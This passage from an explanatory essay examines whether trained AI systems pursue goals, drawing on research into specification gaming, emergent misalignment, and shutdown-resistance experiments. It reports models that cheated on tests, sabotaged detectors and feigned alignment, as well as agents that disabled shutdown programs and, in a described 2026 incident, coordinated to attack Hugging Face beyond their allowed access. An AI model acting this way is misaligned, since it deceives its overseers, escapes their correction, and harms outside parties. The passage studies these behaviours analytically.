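| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
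| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

This is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The tape starts with a 0 in every cell, and the machine starts in state A. It halts only if it reads a 0 while in state E. It first reaches state E after six steps, but it reads a 1 then, so it continues.

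Someone could memorize this table in a few minutes and still not know whether the machine ever halts. It halts after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily run that many, but there seems to be no way to tell whether the machine halts just by reading the instructions.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989 while looking for the "busy beaver", the five-state machine that runs longest before halting. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case (the longest run is 107 steps), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that their machine was the five-state busy beaver. A group of mostly amateur collaborators released a proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains it. The group had to work out whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. One of these enters an endless loop only after more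 than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

Programmers can know every instruction in a small program without knowing whether it will ever stop. One example is a 25-state Turing machine built to check the even numbers above 2 and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and nobody knows yet.

Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but some programs are still predictable. Engineers mostly write programs they can check, and they can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. Such a proof would not have saved the Ariane 5, because the specification for its measuring units left out the new rocket's trajectory and required the shutdown.

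### The boat and the coin

Engineers train a network to improve a score, but that score may not measure what they want. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the engineers did not want. AI companies often call it reward hacking when it happens in training.

The best-known example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training a network to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and they trained the network to maximize those points. The network found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

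This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, because the designers asked for points and got them. A better score is not always enough to prevent such failures, because a network can learn the wrong thing even when the score is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a network in new conditions competently pursues something other than what training was meant to teach.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level full of obstacles, and the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

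The score in CoinRun was exactly what the researchers wanted, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training couldn't distinguish between them. When the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the network missed it much less often. That fix was easy because they knew the network had learned to run to the end. Chatbot developers would have to think of each such coincidence in trillions of words of text, or find it by testing.

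These networks were small and their mistakes hurt nobody, but the experiments are relevant because both networks did what training had rewarded instead of what their designers intended. Whether the boat had a goal at all is a separate question.

### Training on insecure code

Training a language model can have stranger unintended results. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples was about harming people or about AI.

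The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, another model judged about 20% of its answers to be misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never answered like this. The rate of misaligned answers was much lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

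Two control experiments help explain the result. In one, the researchers trained a model on the same number of examples with secure code, and it behaved normally, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the change. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model learned to write the same flawed code but almost never gave misaligned answers.

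Given the control, the flawed code alone is unlikely to explain the result either. The difference seems to be that in the original examples, the assistant quietly gave bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it. The researchers suggested that the model had picked up on the intention these examples implied, though this is an interpretation.

Someone who accepts Samuel's principle could say that the bad behaviour came from the bad examples put into the model. That is true if all of the model's training text counts as input. But the experimenters had trained it to write insecure code, not to recommend enslaving anyone. And a programmer comparing the code in the two insecure datasets line by line would have found no difference.

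### Rewarding a model for cheating

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic looked for a similar effect in conditions closer to those in which a company might produce it by accident (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). They started with a model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as a chatbot.

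Researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a code that means "passed". They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these tricks worked. The model soon learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to do much worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained it to do.

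In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting this sort of cheating. It tried to sabotage the software in 12% of cases, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as those from an ordinary model. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, roughly half its responses included reasoning about how to appear more aligned than it was. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on other tasks.

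The researchers also changed one line of the instructions the model received during training, so that cheating was described as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As in the control with the computer security class, the model learned the same narrow behaviour with much less of the wider misbehaviour when the instructions presented that behaviour as legitimate.

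These figures don't measure how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked. They also tested for sabotage in situations they had set up themselves. Still, it is normal for a company to reward a model for passing tests, and an engineer could easily miss a loophole in a test. Closing the loopholes and using more varied situations in safety training also helped.

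Several other groups have reproduced the basic effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and one of the models had only half a billion weights. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand fairly harmless examples of cheating, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords a grader was counting. After this training, GPT-4.1 talked about ruling people and tried to avoid being shut down.

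In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and other researchers at OpenAI reported finding a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is typical of text written in the voice of an immoral character. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. So developers can often undo this kind of damage if they notice it.

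### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data, and agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a main cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

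Both explanations are forms of specification gaming, and both depend on inferences from what the agents wrote while they worked. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and left much of the reading to AI systems they described as often unreliable. The agents also gained nothing from what they did. Most already had the hidden answer and were trying to get past a further check that OpenAI's scorer did not include.

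OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software, so the skills they used were no surprise, but it had not asked them to attack another company. It calls what they did "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its researchers found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced the cheating. They think this may have made the later behaviour more likely. That would fit Anthropic's findings, but the evidence does not come from a controlled experiment.

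### The reply that people made the mistakes

People who think AI only follows its programming can fairly answer that humans made the mistakes in all of these cases. Engineers left a variable unprotected and didn't test the rocket's units with the Ariane 5's own trajectory. A technician missed a server, and Knight didn't require a second person to check his work. Clark and Amodei chose the wrong score for the boat. Anthropic's researchers rewarded a model for cheating.

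The reply also applies to the Hugging Face incident, where the mistakes were in the objectives and the safeguards. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI ran the tests without protections that it uses for its public products. When it later added its standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems in these tests fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's monitoring system was also not running on these tests, and the company estimates that it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

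So there is no need to blame the machines, and people generally haven't. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle its charges. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested those claims. Rehak and others who want to hold companies to account can accept everything in this section.

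But the reply calls the Ariane 5's explosion a mistake, which means that its engineers did not intend it. The reply therefore concedes that a machine can follow its program and still do harm its makers did not intend.

A defender might stretch the word "intended" to cover any risk that people knowingly take. The SEC's finding that Knight "willfully" broke its rules gives this some support, but the SEC explained that "willfully" here means only that someone knows what he is doing, not that he knows he is breaking a rule. Knight's managers knew what controls they had and chose to trade with them, and they lost $460 million without intending to. Someone who drives home drunk is likewise to blame for a crash he didn't mean to cause.

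A better fallback is that unintended harm is possible but careful people can prevent it. This is partly true, and it is why engineers hold inquiries. The Ariane Board recommended switching off the calculation after lift-off, when it served no purpose, and testing the whole system with realistic flight data. Either step could have saved the rocket. Checking the eighth server again would probably have prevented Knight's losses.

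It is harder to know what to correct in a trained system. The Ariane investigators could identify the conversion that failed, recover its effects from the computer's memory, and reproduce the accident. OpenAI can list conditions that made the agents' attack on Hugging Face more likely, but no equivalent line of code caused it.

Even with ordinary software, people often correct only the mistake they have just seen. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the hours in which that system could run and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send unintended orders.

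## Whether trained systems pursue goals

The software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million worked as programmed, but it had no goal. It did not hide its trades or try to get around the staff who were trying to stop it. The argument about AI danger concerns systems that might do these things in pursuit of a goal. Grey and Segerie describe misaligned systems as ones that "work exactly as programmed" but pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted.

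For this argument, a system can have a goal without being alive or conscious, as a homing missile does, but it must keep steering toward the outcome long enough to carry out a plan. A model that pursues whatever its user asks for could meet this standard and still be harmless if users ask for harmless things. It is harder to establish whether any model has a goal that nobody asked for and keeps it from one task to the next.

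### The intentional stance

You could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits, but that would take far too long. You could instead assume that the program knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and work out which move would then make sense. Dennett calls the second method the intentional stance. In his view, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

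Explaining behavior by attributing goals is useless for some things. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, whereas we can calculate the exact curve from Newton's laws.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. This predicts what the thermostat will do, but so does the equally short rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact to which anyone can sensibly apply the intentional stance.

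On this account, whether something has a goal seems to depend on who is looking at it. List avoids this by treating a successful explanation as evidence that something has a goal, not as all there is to having one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having a licence isn't the same as being able to drive.

List also sets a stricter test for saying that a system makes choices. Viewing it as a choice-making agent must be "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. The thermostat fails this test, and so does List's chess computer. We can say that the computer considers the legal moves and picks the best, but List thinks we can explain its behaviour equally well by describing it as a machine with a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next.

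The verdict on the chess computer is open to question. List acknowledges in a footnote that if stating the mechanical rule requires mentioning the program's score for good positions, we may not have eliminated the goal. We could avoid mentioning the score by listing the right move for every position, but the list would be far too long for anyone to use. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo. One of its networks plays Go well even without looking ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter, and an opponent would learn more from it.

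Language models are more like AlphaGo than like a thermostat in this respect, and List says an AI system could pass his test if it were too complex for anyone to explain mechanically in practice. But his test is for free will, which requires more than the danger argument does. A homing missile would probably fail the test, since engineers can explain its steering as a simple mechanism, but it would still be dangerous to the pilot it was chasing.

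### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. An observer starts with many hypotheses of each kind and checks how well they predicted what the system did. If the observer initially thinks agents and devices equally likely, the result is:

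```
P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)
```

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses taken together, and D is its probability under the device hypotheses.

Suppose a robot passes ten two-way forks in a maze and at each one takes the turn that leads to its charger. One hypothesis is that the robot is an agent heading for the charger, which takes the correct turn nine times out of ten. This gives the ten correct turns a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The other hypothesis is that the robot is a device following a fixed list of ten turns. Only one of the 1,024 possible lists matches the robot's path, and we had no reason to favour that list before watching the robot, so this hypothesis gives the behaviour a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If we considered the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot is an agent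 is now over 99%.

If the robot had instead turned left every time, and five of those turns had led away from the charger, the probability of those turns under the agent hypothesis would have been about 0.000006. The same calculation would put the chance that the robot is an agent heading for the charger at less than 1%.

The researchers tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, of which there were about 10¹⁴, a table determined each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The agent hypotheses fitted some paths better, and the device hypotheses fitted others better. The method can also recognize an agent that changes its goal, as long as the changes are rare.

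The answer depends on the hypotheses an observer starts with, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the definition "relative". The method also considers only what the system actually did, so Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it could mistake a lucky accident for an agent. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so stops the water without trying to.

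### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues would instead ask what happens when a system's actions start to have different effects. An agent, on their definition, would respond by changing its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. If W stands for the way a system's actions affect the world, and π(W) for the policy it adopts once it has had a chance to learn about W, the idea is roughly this:

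```
The system is an agent if π(W′) ≠ π(W) for some relevant change from W to W′.
```

They illustrate it with a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that has learned this goes right.

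Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The cheese hasn't moved, but setting off to the left now gets it with probability 0.70. If the mouse learns about the ice and starts setting off to the left, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

The rock fails this test. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water flows past it.

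A thermostat fails too. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

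They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. Retraining a network in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but once training ends, the network usually can't adapt because its weights no longer change. In their view, simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". Samuel could have accepted this description of his checkers program.

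Language models are an exception because people can teach them things without retraining them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a model can learn from its prompt. Suppose an agent built on a language model is freeing space on a server by deleting old files. Someone then tells it that the delete command on this server only moves files to another folder on the same disk. If the agent starts emptying that folder, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

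A critic could say that the agent's real policy is "read the prompt and respond to it", and that this policy hasn't changed because the weights haven't. But a driver who hears that a bridge is closed and takes another road could also be following an unchanged policy of listening to the traffic news. Most people would still say that she adapted because she wanted to get somewhere.

The same kind of experiment can help identify the goal. If the server agent changes its behaviour only when doing so affects how much space is free, its goal is probably free space. If it settles for a command that only makes the disk look emptier to the user, its goal is probably a satisfied user or a good rating. MacDermott and colleagues use this idea to define coherence as how similar a system's goal remains from one decision to the next. They note that more intelligent systems are not necessarily more coherent.

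### Building towers

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

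```
goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)
```

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is what it would get by acting at random, and "full use" is what it would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Acting at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities should give 18, and it builds one of 17.1. The model gained 2.1 centimetres over random out of a possible 3, so it scores 0.7.

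To estimate "full use", the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In the two-block task, a model could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10% on average or a little less, so measuring each block several times would give a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block that well.

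They also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build such towers while random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them, and to do all of this with blocks of unknown height. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of their abilities on some tasks.

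The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable trait of a model. The prompt also had an effect, though a smaller one than one might expect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

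These results count against the idea that every language model relentlessly pursues whatever goal it has. They are weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable than the ones tested. Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goal in the prompt. They suggest that a model might cut its measurements short because its developers had trained it to answer briefly and finish promptly. If so, a low score would show that the model was balancing the task against something else, not that it lacked goals.

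### Mazes and useless keys

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, to reach a goal square in mazes of different sizes. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time.

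The model chose a best move about 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. When the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly, whereas a model that had only learned to favour one direction should have done worse.

In another set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

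The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The CoinRun network behaved similarly, running to the end of the level because coins had always been there. Nobody had asked GPT-OSS-20B to collect keys, yet it was drawn to them in many mazes. It is less clear whether this attraction should be called a goal. In the mazes without a door, the model reached the goal square 98.9% of the time, so the key distracted it but rarely kept it from getting there.

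To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction showed approximately where the model and the goal square were, but captured little about the walls. This helped explain some of the model's mistakes, since on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal square using an inaccurate representation of the maze.

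From the model's internal activity before it began to reason, the researchers could also predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. This is still far from reading out a complete plan. The real maze also explained more of the model's moves overall than the reconstruction did, and the researchers could change the model's behaviour only by altering its activity in all its layers at once. They have therefore shown that the model contains information about the goal, but not exactly how it uses that information.

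### What a chatbot wants

An experimenter who puts a model in a maze knows what goal it is supposed to have, but a chatbot's goal is an open question. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) approach this question through interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's. On these theories, a chatbot's desires are whichever ones would make the best sense of its behavior.

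Developers begin by training a chatbot to predict the next word, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot wants to predict well. A system that wanted its predictions to succeed would have a reason to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as the alphabet, and chatbots don't do this.

The chatbot might instead want to help its users, or it might want their approval. These desires usually lead to the same answer, so ordinary conversations don't distinguish them. A better test is to have a user show the chatbot a bad business plan while obviously hoping for praise. A chatbot that wanted to help would point out the flaws, and one that wanted approval might not. If the chatbot pointed out the flaws to some users and praised the plan to others, depending on how they phrased the question, no single desire would explain its answers very well.

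Critics take such inconsistency as a sign that a language model is only a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that statistically fits its input without believing or wanting anything. List answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs. Accurate beliefs about the world might help the model predict, just as an investor who cares only about money has a reason to form accurate beliefs about companies. Researchers have to examine the models to find out whether training has produced such states.

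### Lessons from the apes

In the 1970s, several research teams taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought she had invented a word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, later studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers to get what he wanted.

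Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) think that research on AI *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, risks repeating this history. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see similar habits in studies of scheming. They think researchers should keep looking for scheming, but more rigorously.

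There is a strong case against inferring goals from how language models behave in experiments. The models have learned from a lot of fiction, including many stories about computers that turn on their makers. An experimenter tells a model that it must achieve some aim at all costs, lets it discover that someone plans to replace it, and leaves it few options besides giving in or betraying the people in charge. The model then acts like the computers in those stories. The experimenter publishes the most dramatic transcript and writes that the model "wanted" to survive. Without a comparison that removes the threat or changes the instructions, nobody can tell whether the model has a goal or is only continuing a familiar story.

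### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

A dispute about shutdown shows how such a comparison can change the interpretation. Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, they were told that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on, even when instructed to allow themselves to be shut down, which looked like an instinct for survival.

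Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, both at Google DeepMind, re-examined this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model treated solving the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the instructions to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

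This is good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions should have kept resisting, or at least looked for a less obvious way to resist. The finding also suggests an easy remedy.

Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish replied with more experiments. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. In some versions of the experiment, a model did so in up to 97% of its attempts. But the results also support part of the DeepMind explanation, because the rate varied a great deal with how clearly and emphatically the instructions told models to allow shutdown. Models obeyed less often when this instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally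 put their most important instructions there.

Another reply is that the DeepMind explanation is correct but less reassuring than it seems. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish maths problems behaves much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot, which would resist being unplugged only because it had games to win. The clearer instructions worked because they changed what the model was supposed to achieve. Such instructions help only if their writer foresees the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown, and Palisade's researchers had already tried to address that conflict in one of their prompts.

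The comparison with apes also has limits. Researchers wanted to know whether Washoe understood a language, which a single striking episode could not show. But one episode is enough to show that a model can disable a shutdown program, because the program either runs or it doesn't. The episode can't show how often this would happen in normal use, or why it happened.

### Playing a role

Perhaps a chatbot that seems to want something is only playing a character who wants it. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a pirate or a frightened computer. On this view, if it begs not to be switched off, we have no more reason to believe it is afraid than to believe an actor playing Hamlet has lost his father.

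This is a reasonable objection to taking a chatbot's word for what it wants, but it offers much less reassurance about what the chatbot will do. If an actor playing a burglar takes the money from a real safe, the owner has lost it even if the actor was only playing a part. Shanahan and his co-authors make this point themselves, warning that a system playing someone who fights to survive could do as much harm as a person really fighting to survive.

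The difference between playing a role and pursuing a goal still matters for predicting what a model will do next. If a model is playing a role that the prompt suggested, it should stop when the prompt changes or when someone tells it that the situation is real. Developers could then prevent much of the harm by controlling what the model reads. A model that is pursuing a goal may continue despite such changes.

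But training can also make a role permanent. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, models such as GPT-4o sometimes answered unrelated questions in the voice of an immoral character without being asked to. If a model plays the same role in every conversation, calling the behavior a role doesn't help us predict when it will stop.

List considers a related objection, that most AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it is awake. He also points out that people can give a system a long-running task, such as having a drone watch a coastline and decide how to respond to whatever turns up. Once prompted, the system could keep acting for as long as the task lasts.

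### Stable goals and prompted behaviour

Researchers can distinguish an unwanted goal that a model carries with it from behaviour that a particular prompt brings out, because the two should respond differently to changes in an experiment:

| Change to the experiment | If the model has a stable goal | If the prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions but keep their meaning | It pursues the same outcome | Its behaviour may change a lot |
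| Remove hints of a story about a rebellious AI | It still pursues the outcome | It stops |
| Clearly forbid the behaviour | It may look for a less obvious way | It stops |
| Give it an unrelated task in which it could bring about the same outcome | It takes the opportunity | It does the task |

No one could be confident that a model had a stable goal unless it pursued the same outcome through most of these changes. It should also find new means when someone blocks the old ones, since a habit could survive a change of wording too. For example, a model that ends every answer with a compliment might only have a verbal tic.

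The DeepMind result belongs in the last column, and so does OpenAI's finding that its standard instructions and software greatly reduced its models' tendency to attack computer systems. Palisade's later results are mixed. Interference continued after a clear prohibition, which suggests a stable goal, but how often it happened depended on where the prohibition appeared, which is evidence against one.

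Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests provides some of the better evidence that training can produce stable tendencies. The model also misbehaved in situations that had little in common with the tests. But the researchers did not show that all this misbehaviour served one outcome. The model might have acquired a general disposition to behave badly. Such a disposition would be dangerous in a different way from a goal, because it would be less persistent but harder to anticipate.

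A goal that depends on the prompt can also be dangerous. An agent's instructions usually stay in its context while it works, so the goal they produce can last for the whole task, even if it takes hours. A company may give the same instructions to thousands of copies of a model. If those instructions include finishing the task but not when to stop, the copies could all resist shutdown for the same reason, even though each would have complied if one more sentence had told it to.
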